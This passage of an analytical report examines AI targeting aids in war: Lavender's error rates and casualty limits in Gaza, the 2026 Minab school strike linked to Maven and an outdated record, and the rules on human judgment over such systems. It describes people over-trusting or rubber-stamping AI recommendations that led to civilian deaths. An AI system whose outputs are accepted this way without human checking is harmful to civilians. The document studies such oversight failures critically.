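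The 20-second figure is an estimate by one officer, B., for one step of the approval process. He checked dozens of names a day and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A collateral damage check still had to follow. The Post reports that vetting a proposal from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, in a targeting centre where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock. That range covers buildings as well as people, so B.'s estimate could still be right for junior militants.

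The Post's sources also described minimal checks. Two said the military used to require two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times a target only had to be male.

Practice seems to have varied between units. Some officers told the Times that they confirmed a man as a militant only after listening to calls in which he talked about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three said a listing in Lavender was enough in their units. Listening to the calls gave officers a chance to clear someone whom Lavender had marked by mistake, which looking up the name did not.

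The military denied that it ever had a policy of relying on Lavender alone, and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who did. According to Space War, a spokesman said every target needs approval from both an intelligence officer and a field commander.

### What the 10% leaves out

A 10 percent error rate among the 37,000 people Lavender marked would mean 3,700 errors, and the Lieber Institute at West Point writes that the military may have misidentified thousands of civilians. But there is no public figure for how many of these people the military attacked.

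The error rate is also uncertain, mainly because it is unclear what counted as correct. According to +972, the check tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is broader than membership in its armed wing. One source said that the data used to train Lavender included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers counted such people as correct matches, more than 10% of the list could have been civilians. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since a random sample of 300 would normally come within about 3.5 percentage points of the true figure.

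The error rate also depends on the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of "Hamas operative" brought in police and civil defence workers. Suppose that a high threshold marks 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly. Lowering it adds 17,000 people, and 30% of them are marked wrongly because the evidence against them is weaker. The number of wrong names rises from 2,000 to 7,100, or 19% of the list. The split and the 30% are invented, but the error rate is likely to rise whenever the threshold falls. An officer who still assumed 90% accuracy would be relying on Lavender too much.

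Listening for a male voice does not protect a civilian man on the list. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. In those cases, hearing a man on the phone would seem to confirm the mistaken identification.

### How many civilian deaths commanders accepted

Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a fighter of the lowest rank. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. The limit was sometimes five and rarely ten or more. The order supports the higher of the two figures that +972 published. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after the attack, but said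 its methods had consistently complied with the law.

A second order, on 8 October, let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials described this as a cap, and the military removed it two days later. On 5 November, the leadership began requiring special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a junior militant who posed no immediate danger to Israeli ground troops. By late January, nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians needed special permission, except those on Hamas's top commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten or fewer.

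B. remembered the limits differently, as 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number. His unit may have had tighter limits than the general order, or he may have misremembered.

How many strikes combined automatic lists with high casualty limits also depends on the timing. Another officer, "E.", told +972 that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. If E. is right, the two practices barely overlapped. A different source said that the tracking lists grew to include everyone marked by Lavender a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and there are no public weekly figures for strikes on junior militants.

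The casualty limit could matter more than misidentification. Suppose 100 strikes on people marked by Lavender kill an average of five bystanders each, and ten of the people marked are civilians. The strikes kill 510 civilians. Reviewers who caught every mistake would cancel ten strikes and save 60 people. A stricter limit that halved the average number of bystander deaths would save 250. The average of five is invented, but the stricter limit would save more people unless very few bystanders die per strike.

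### Counting people by their phones

Officers could stay within a casualty limit only if they knew roughly how many people were in a building. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that intelligence officers routinely used a simple model:

people in the building = prewar residents × share of people still in the area.

The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most a few city blocks in size, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels. If the model showed that half of a sector's residents had left, officers assumed that half had left each building. In an example from +972's investigation, a house that normally held ten people counted as five. To save time, the army did not watch the house to check the estimate. The American method also relies on assumed populations, but its tables use the maximum density for each kind of building.

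A soldier told the Post that his unit had to use a version of this method for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software showed a green light if estimated occupancy was 25% or less, and a green light was enough to pass a building to a commander for a decision.

A phone can lose power or signal while its owner stays in the area. If 60% of residents remain but only a third of their phones work, phone activity falls to 20% of its prewar level, and the light turns green. Children without phones distort the result less when the software compares current phone activity with prewar activity, because they are missing from both figures. They distort it more in the version the Post describes, which divides the number of people inferred from phones by the total number thought to live in the district.

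The prewar numbers may also have been poor. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes data that the Israeli military published online in 2024, apparently by mistake. The data seems to come from systems for tracking evacuation and projecting civilian harm. According to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, the data's population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census.

Even an accurate estimate of how many people remain in a sector can be badly wrong for one building, because people who stay behind often shelter together. Suppose ten houses hold ten people each and half leave. If the other 50 crowd into two of the houses, those two hold 25 each, but the estimate for each is still five. Officers chose some houses using "Where's Daddy?", a program that alerted them when a target came home. The error is probably worse for those houses, because a man's family is more likely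 to be at home when he is.

On 16 November 2023, Israel hit a house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside and that at least 42 of them died. The neighbourhood was largely empty by then. If the model put the share of residents still there at 25%, its estimate for the house would have been four people. The estimate officers actually used is not public, but a mid-ranking officer would have had the authority to approve a strike with a figure of four, and not one with a figure of 52. An approver could carefully weigh four expected deaths against the value of the tunnel and approve a strike he would have refused had he known the real number.

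Information about the target also went out of date. In mid-November 2023, aircraft tried to kill a money changer seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

Some officers used more careful methods, such as hacking a target's phone to hear who was near him or tracing the phones of a building's other residents. This could take more than an hour, and officers often lacked the time to do it for low-ranking militants. The IDF says it uses various methods and intelligence to make each assessment as accurate as circumstances allow, but its statement to the Times did not address questions about the model.

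Counting the dead after strikes would have exposed the model's errors. +972's sources said that the army dropped its usual damage checks for strikes on junior militants, and 11 officers told the Times that it rarely tried to count dead civilians even when it reviewed a strike. From November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was inaccurate.

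Just Security points out that statistics can be more accurate than conventional intelligence. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians estimated German tank production at 246 a month, and German records later showed 245, while intelligence reports had claimed 1,400. A population model might also be better than nothing when no other information is available. But Just Security argues that Israel could have used its drones and cameras to check many buildings, and that using the model without doing so breached the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

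### Rubber stamp or accepted risk

+972 portrays many reviewers as a rubber stamp. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues conclude that early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing the Post's investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

The Post's reporting supports their point about commanders better than their point about reviews lasting seconds. It shows that the military lowered the standard of proof and accepted a crude measure of occupancy. But the Post does not claim that +972 was wrong, and some of its own sources describe the same minimal check. Commanders are also prominent in +972's account, where officers describe a measured error rate, an adjustable threshold and permission from above to use the lists. One said officers went ahead without being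 sure about a target because "statistically it's fine". The two accounts agree on much, and the main factual dispute is how common the shortest reviews were.

Suppose commanders know that about one in ten of Lavender's names is wrong, but decide to go ahead and tell officers to check only that the target is male. An officer who makes only that check, in 20 seconds, is following policy, and may have an accurate idea of how often Lavender is wrong. Wrong targets pass because commanders have removed the checks that would catch them, so training the officer to be more sceptical would change little. He would be showing automation bias if his orders required a second source and he approved a target because of Lavender's score, despite a recording in the file that cast doubt on the man's membership in an armed group.

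B. defended the software by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief and anger can indeed distort a person's judgment of the evidence. But people in the same state of mind chose the threshold and the casualty limits, so the policy wasn't necessarily reasonable either. Another officer thought the permissive limits for strikes on senior commanders had "an element of revenge".

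Commanders can also show automation bias. If they kept relying on the 90% figure after lowering the threshold, they trusted Lavender more than the evidence warranted. B. said that officers stopped making fuller checks once they saw that the software was usually right, which resembles the drop in vigilance found in laboratory studies. The Post's sources said that analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so some may not have known that they were relying on software.

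Some decisions were made on an individual officer's initiative rather than because of official policy or misplaced trust in a score. One officer told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own because the number of attacks had fallen.

The results of *Black Box Warfare* slightly favour the policy explanation. If Israeli personnel tend to be wary of software when they can decide for themselves, orders and the demand for targets are a likelier cause of bulk approval than a general preference for machines. However, the experiment's participants had no superiors shouting for more targets, as B. said he did.

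### Records that would tell them apart

Military records could show how much each explanation contributed.

| Record | Evidence of policy | Evidence of automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Dated orders on vetting | Officers had to check only the target's sex | Officers had to find other evidence and did not |
| Logs of what each reviewer opened | Reviewers made every required check | Reviewers skipped required checks on names with high scores |
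| Evidence in the file against a wrong target | Reviewers had no access to it or no duty to look | Reviewers saw it and followed the score |
| Lavender's thresholds and test results | Commanders knew the error rate at each threshold and accepted it | Commanders assumed 90% accuracy at every threshold |

Reviewers could also skip a check out of haste or indifference. The best test would compare how they reviewed Lavender's names with how they reviewed targets that human analysts had proposed in the same week. If they skipped the same checks for both, trust in software was probably not the reason.

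None of these records is public. The military told the Times that a panel was investigating hundreds of strikes. By December 2024, the military was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike on foreign aid workers, and nobody had faced charges.

A 2025 investigation used a military database that named 8,900 dead fighters. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by May, so the named fighters made up 17% of the total. The 8,900 figure is a minimum because, as an opinion piece in The Forward notes, the military does not claim to have identified every fighter it killed. Even a complete count of dead fighters would not reveal Lavender's error rate, because the total includes people who died in ground fighting and in strikes on other targets. To measure it, investigators would have to trace a sample of the people Lavender marked, including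 survivors, and independently establish who they were.

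## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The database that American forces use to develop targets still listed the building as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's armed forces. Reporters have followed this single target record, whereas most public evidence about Lavender concerns thousands of names at once.

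Satellite images, video and witnesses establish fairly well what happened on the ground. Much less is certain about what happened inside the US military, because the Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November, according to O'Connor. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg or CNN. Many other outlets have repeated their accounts, so a claim that appears in ten articles may come from only two or three people.

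### The school on the old base

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. The Los Angeles Times, which carried Bloomberg's investigation, dates the last of the walls and entrances to 2017. It also describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Anyone could also have found the school online, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows.

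In 2019 an American intelligence analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site. The analyst wrote a remark about them in a digital tool that nobody had linked to the official target database, and the remark never reached commanders. People familiar with the investigation gave this account in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). It is unclear how much the analyst had understood, because the article's summary mentions a warning that the site had become a school, but its text describes only remarks about changes there. A remark about a new wall, for example, might have led someone to look again, but a warning that the site was a school should have been enough to put the building on the no-strike list.

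Even a link between the two systems might not have corrected the record, because other people reviewed the building several more times over the following years and none of them updated the database. It is unclear from the reporting what they looked at.

Old records were a general problem. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

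### From the record to the missiles

In the last days of February, the Trump administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was a high priority for US Central Command, which ran the campaign. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Officials have not explained how much of that recommendation came from software and how much from people.

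Analysts were updating old records before the attack but did not finish. According to CNN's July report, which Aydogan (2026) summarises, they started with mobile and more threatening sites and left fixed ones for later. This order makes sense if the main worry is that a target will move before the missile arrives, but it does not help identify fixed buildings whose use has changed.

The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts on records that needed rechecking. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders set these alerts aside and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. "It was obviously old info," one source said. Two of the three said the commanders set the alerts aside for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war.

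Officers at Central Command then worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March, citing people briefed on the preliminary inquiry. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting, an optional check by intelligence agencies, on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder's account does not make clear whether Central Command requested this check. Published accounts also do not name the officer who approved the target or describe what that officer saw.

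Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school building and its grounds. They hit at about 10:45 in the morning, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to the provincial governor, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school. In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), Jeremy Scahill of the investigative outlet Drop Site News recounts that a preschool teacher nearby told her children to get under their desks after the first explosion, and that a second quickly followed. Other munitions hit the base next door, and satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres.

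Nothing in the public record suggests that the missiles missed their target. Neither the success estimate nor the collateral damage estimate for the strike is public. If planners gave the target a high success estimate, it was correct about the damage. The collateral damage estimate could have been zero, because the American method excludes people inside a site that staff classify as purely military.

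### The dead

The published tolls range from just over 150 to 182.

| Source | Killed | Of whom children |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times (Bloomberg) | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| Amnesty International, cited by Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Drop Site News, cited by WBOI | at least 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | at least 157 | "the vast majority" |
| Just Security | at least 165 | no separate figure |
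| Iran's ambassador to the UN | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

The Airwars (2026) assessment, last updated on 8 October, includes people killed at a pharmacy beside the school and records at least 95 wounded. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) shows that the ambassador's figure dates from the first two weeks.

Iranian state media and Drop Site disagree about who died as well as how many. State media count 14 teachers and 168 children, while Drop Site counts 26 teachers and 120 children. The higher total can't simply be Drop Site's list with more names added, because it includes fewer teachers. The counts by Amnesty, Drop Site and Airwars are close, though they may share sources.

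### Waiting for one warning and dismissing another

Officials describe at least five failures. They rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Failure | Who describes it | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrected the record | People familiar with the investigation; satellite images confirm the changes | What the 2019 remark said |
| Staff expected Maven to flag bad data | Officials involved in the investigation | How many staff, and which checks they skipped |
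| Commanders set warnings aside | Three CNN sources | Who saw the warning on this record |
| Preparing the target list took minutes instead of hours | People involved in the investigation | Whether the slower process would have exposed the error |
| No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site | Officials involved in the investigation | Whether a review would have exposed the error |

The second failure is the clearest sign of automation bias. The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. If they skipped their own checks as a result, they made an omission error. It is unclear why they expected this of Maven. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence,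 and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake.

Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agree with the company that the government formally has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand what the software does differently from what the contract says. Palantir employees with security clearances work at Central Command's headquarters to keep Maven running. They might have been able to correct the misunderstanding, but nobody has reported whether they knew about it.

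Palantir claimed a larger role in the campaign in March, when its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called the war the first large operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by technology and AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Palantir can consistently take credit for speed and disclaim responsibility for the data, but an old error in a record can do more damage when a platform turns records into targets faster.

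CNN's account of the commanders points away from automation bias. If a commander saw an alert that a record was out of date and approved the strike anyway, heeding the alert would have been safer. The sources blame haste rather than distrust of the alerts, so it isn't a clear case of algorithm aversion either. It looks more like the decisions in Gaza to accept a known risk of error in exchange for more targets. US officials have neither confirmed nor denied the report.

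The two accounts can both be true. Commanders may have dismissed an alert in the target-development platform while staff elsewhere waited for Maven to produce one. Whether the alert also appeared in Maven is not public. If it did not, Maven users would have seen no warning on a record that another program had already marked as doubtful.

The alerts may also have been too common to attract attention. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 600 of 1,000 records carried an alert and that six of the 600 were wrong. A commander who ignored every alert would be right 594 times and would still strike six wrong targets. After a few dozen harmless alerts, the commander would see little reason to stop for the next one. The real share of records with alerts is not public.

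### Speed and the older error

Unnamed sources told Semafor that people rather than AI were to blame (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab in a series of American errors that includes a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. The Kabul strike did not involve Maven, so the United States could clearly make such mistakes without it.

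The site's history supports this view. American intelligence had already classified it as a naval facility when the analyst looked at it in 2019, years before the war, so the classification did not originate with Maven. The site had probably been on file as a possible target for some time, though not necessarily on a strike list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also cautions that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

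Cooper's statement is compatible with everything the officials describe. People approved the target based on a bad record. Defense One (2026) makes the better argument against Maven, that it lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps between proposing and selecting a target. The cut in list preparation time from hours to minutes supports the point about speed.

It is harder to show that the lost hours would have saved the school. Reviewers had several chances to catch the error between 2019 and 2026, when no war was about to start, and they missed it each time. A slower process would have helped only if somebody had used the time to compare the record with a recent picture. Larry Lewis, a civilian-harm researcher, told Newsweek that civilian casualties in his experience often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI copies the existing process, he said,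 "it can speed up that type of error". On present evidence, Maven seems to have passed along an old error quickly, while some of its users thought it was checking for errors.

### The missing specialists

Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most such units, and the teams that Bloomberg's sources described lost roughly 90% of their staff. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up to develop this work, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2026).

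Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both staff cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. More specialists would not have caught more errors if commanders never consulted them. Central Command later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon's watchdog had concluded that the department "may not comply" with its policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have.

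These specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether non-combatants are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The school had its own website, so a map of schools near the base might well have included it. But the officials said it was unclear whether such checks would have raised questions about Minab.

The size of the list would also have been a problem. Ten specialists sharing 1,000 targets, at an hour per target, would each have needed 100 hours, or ten long working days. A sensible team would have reviewed targets in towns and near homes first, including Minab, but planners would have had to give the team the list early enough.

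### Which change would have stopped it?

The change most likely to have saved the school is a rule that nobody may approve a fixed target with an overdue record until an analyst has compared the record with recent images. The warning about overdue records already existed, so the rule would have required no new software. Clues to the school had been visible from above since at least 2018. Because the building could not move, the strike could also have waited until later in the campaign.

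One serious objection, which Semafor's report makes, is that reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old and new satellite photographs would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls, the painted façade and the play markings had appeared. Someone may therefore have looked at a picture of the school and taken it for a naval facility, perhaps because they were checking only the building's outline or coordinates. The rule would have worked only if it had required the analyst to confirm the building's use and compare the image with an older one.

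Checking the records would also have delayed the strikes. At an hour each, the 600 overdue records in the earlier example would have taken 30 analysts two ten-hour days. Commanders who wanted surprise might have refused to wait for the whole list, but they could have struck the checked targets first.

The alternatives look weaker. A correct database entry in 2019 would have removed the error at its source, but the later reviewers' failures suggest that linking the systems would not have guaranteed a correct entry. Without a duty to look at new evidence, staff could have spent any extra time choosing weapons. A flag in Maven would have helped staff who were relying on Maven, but commanders had reportedly just overridden a similar flag in another program. Restoring the civilian-harm team might have worked if commanders had let it see the target.

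Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, holds the command responsible, saying there is no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also describes targeting as a neglected career and says that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A rule requiring more checking would need enough trained analysts to carry it out.

### The inquiries

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. On 9 March, President Trump still suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks of its own. Two days later, The New York Times reported the preliminary finding of American responsibility. By June, according to Airwars, the government had publicly acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the Revolutionary Guard base.

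Cooper ordered the full investigation, and an Air Force general from outside his command led it. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has kept it under review since. Separately, analysts routinely assess the damage from a strike in stages. They completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, the DIA usually goes through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this third stage by early July, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

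Cohen's sources disagree about the reason. One said the two examinations could have run at the same time and that the Pentagon was "in damage control". A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that Central Command needed more time after April because the failures went back years and involved many layers. The official's explanation is plausible for a record with this history, but it does not explain why Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the witnesses had said when others, who might have learned from it, were still launching strikes on Iran.

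In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections took place on 3 November, and the report was still secret on 26 November. Trump has said he doesn't think a conclusive report is possible, though he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake may have caused the strike.

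Members of Congress have tried to force the release of the Pentagon's report on the strike. In June, senators moved to block Hegseth's travel funds until he handed it over (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on, so under that wording the 30 days might not have begun.

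Without waiting for the American report, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had broken its duty to check, as far as feasible, whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at the school and in Lamerd, where a strike the same day killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

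In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had reached a similar view of the precautions, based solely on the fact that the intelligence was outdated. Amnesty International called the strike unlawful and added that Iran should move civilians away from military sites where feasible. None of these findings depends on whether Maven worked as intended, because the people attacking a target have the duty to verify it.

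### What Palantir changed

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. It searches for facts that would rule the target out and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. No other results are public, including how many targets the function has examined, how many of its flags were correct and how many wrong targets it failed to flag.

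Some of the staff who expected Maven to notice bad data would now be partly correct, which could make them check even less themselves. The function's value also depends on the sources it can search. A comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts have proposed, might have found the school in Minab, while one limited to the official database would have found a naval facility. Palantir has not said whether the function can read the tool that held the analyst's 2019 remark.

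## Rules that require human judgment

The United Nations mission that condemned the Minab strike relied on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The duty is the same whether an analyst or a vision model found the target, so it applies when planners use decision support systems, even though the article doesn't mention them.

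The Protocol binds only the states that have ratified it, and the United States, Israel and Iran have not. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes the duty to verify targets in its study of customary law, the rules that bind states whether or not they have ratified a treaty. The United States has criticised the study's method, though it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

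### What is feasible at a pace the commander chose

Another treaty, on incendiary weapons, defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide can meet that standard with few precautions, but the standard is harder to apply to a planned strike because the commander created some of the circumstances.

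Suppose 20 analysts have ten hours to check 1,000 targets. That allows 12 minutes per target. An hour each would have been feasible if the commander had started five working days earlier or limited the first day's list to 200 targets. Article 57 applies to people who plan attacks as well as those who order them, which suggests that the duty to verify targets also covers the choice of date and list length. Otherwise a commander could reduce the duty by hurrying. Surprise is a legitimate military consideration and may justify hitting launchers before anyone has finished checking the depots, but it is a weaker reason for striking a fixed building with an overdue record on the same morning.

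Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that non-governmental organisations fear AI-enabled operations may move too fast for militaries to take all feasible precautions. It cites a sworn declaration, filed in a lawsuit against xAI, in which the Pentagon's AI chief said Grok contributed to Maven workflows used to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, but the rate alone does not prove a breach of the duty to take precautions.

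### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, binds the American armed forces as policy. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

The directive covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each one. Maven proposes a target, a person approves it, and a separate missile flies to the coordinates. On an ordinary reading, only the missile, not Maven, is a weapon system.

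Lawmakers seem to read the directive that way too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal to extend it to AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls that a "big change", which suggests that the directive doesn't already cover such software. Its scope may still be disputed. If a platform sends coordinates straight to a munition, a lawyer could argue that the two form one weapon system with semi-autonomous functions. The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing how it classifies Maven.

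In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, and it is unclear whether the new version has come out. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who has praised Maven's newer language models, had told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating". His examples were mine-hunting systems for the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors that must hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. These are reasons to revise the rules for fast autonomous weapons, but they have little bearing on how an officer should check a building before approving a strike on it.

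The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 points towards fewer restrictions. It includes Defense Secretary Hegseth's order that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to the break with Anthropic. Liang reads the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. If the law is the only limit on how officers use a model, the duty to verify matters more, because the directive probably doesn't cover software that only recommends.

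### International texts on automation bias

Two international texts address automation bias by name, and Kahn and colleagues quote both. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which has the wider reach, urges states in Provision G to train personnel who "use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. That wording includes an officer who approves strikes using Maven. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is a political commitment that no court can enforce.

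Training is also easier to promise than to assess. A state could satisfy the provision with a one-hour lecture. The engine-fire trials with pilots suggest that understanding a system's limits may not change what people do under pressure.

The other text comes from a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Its May 2025 draft would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detection would be an advance over training, because a military would have to measure how often its people accept wrong outputs. But the draft covers weapons that choose their own targets, not strikes that a person approves one by one, where automation bias can most obviously occur.

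The group later agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding its legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). At the Geneva review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended early on 21 November 2026, states then gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

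About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so one objection can block a text. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu nonetheless called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The dispute matters less for targeting platforms than it appears to, because a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered Maven's part in the Minab strike, even if every state had ratified it.

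### The civilian-harm plan

The Pentagon's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) contains the American rules most closely related to checking targets, though they don't focus on AI. The plan set out to help commanders understand who lives around a target, reduce the danger to them, investigate harm and learn from it. It binds the Pentagon as internal policy and applies however staff found the target, including with decision support systems.

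The protection that the department's civilian-harm policy offers depends on having staff to carry it out. In May 2026, after deep staffing cuts, the inspector general found that the department "may not comply" with the policy. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence is harder to remove than the staff because federal law requires it. The administration has tried to close the centre but needs Congress to change the law, according to a defence official cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*.

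According to its own text, the plan suits both counterterrorism and large wars. In the same article, however, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful against a country like China. He is probably right that specialists could not spend days studying every target in such a war. But this kind of review is most practical for targets like Minab, a fixed site near homes that was on a list prepared before the war began.

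Just Security suggests applying the plan directly to software. Evaluators would test whether a platform labels tanks correctly, whether it identifies civilians and protected buildings, and whether its output helps operators notice the danger to them. A platform could pass a vehicle accuracy test and still present a school as a naval facility.

### What Congress may add

The defence authorisation act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. Two versions of the 2027 act would go further.

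Section 1647 of the Senate version covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which includes understanding the operational context and being able to supervise the system, intervene or stop it. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers that require different levels of human judgment. It would also have to train people to question and override outputs, keep the data and logic behind target selection, and maintain a repository of failures and near misses.

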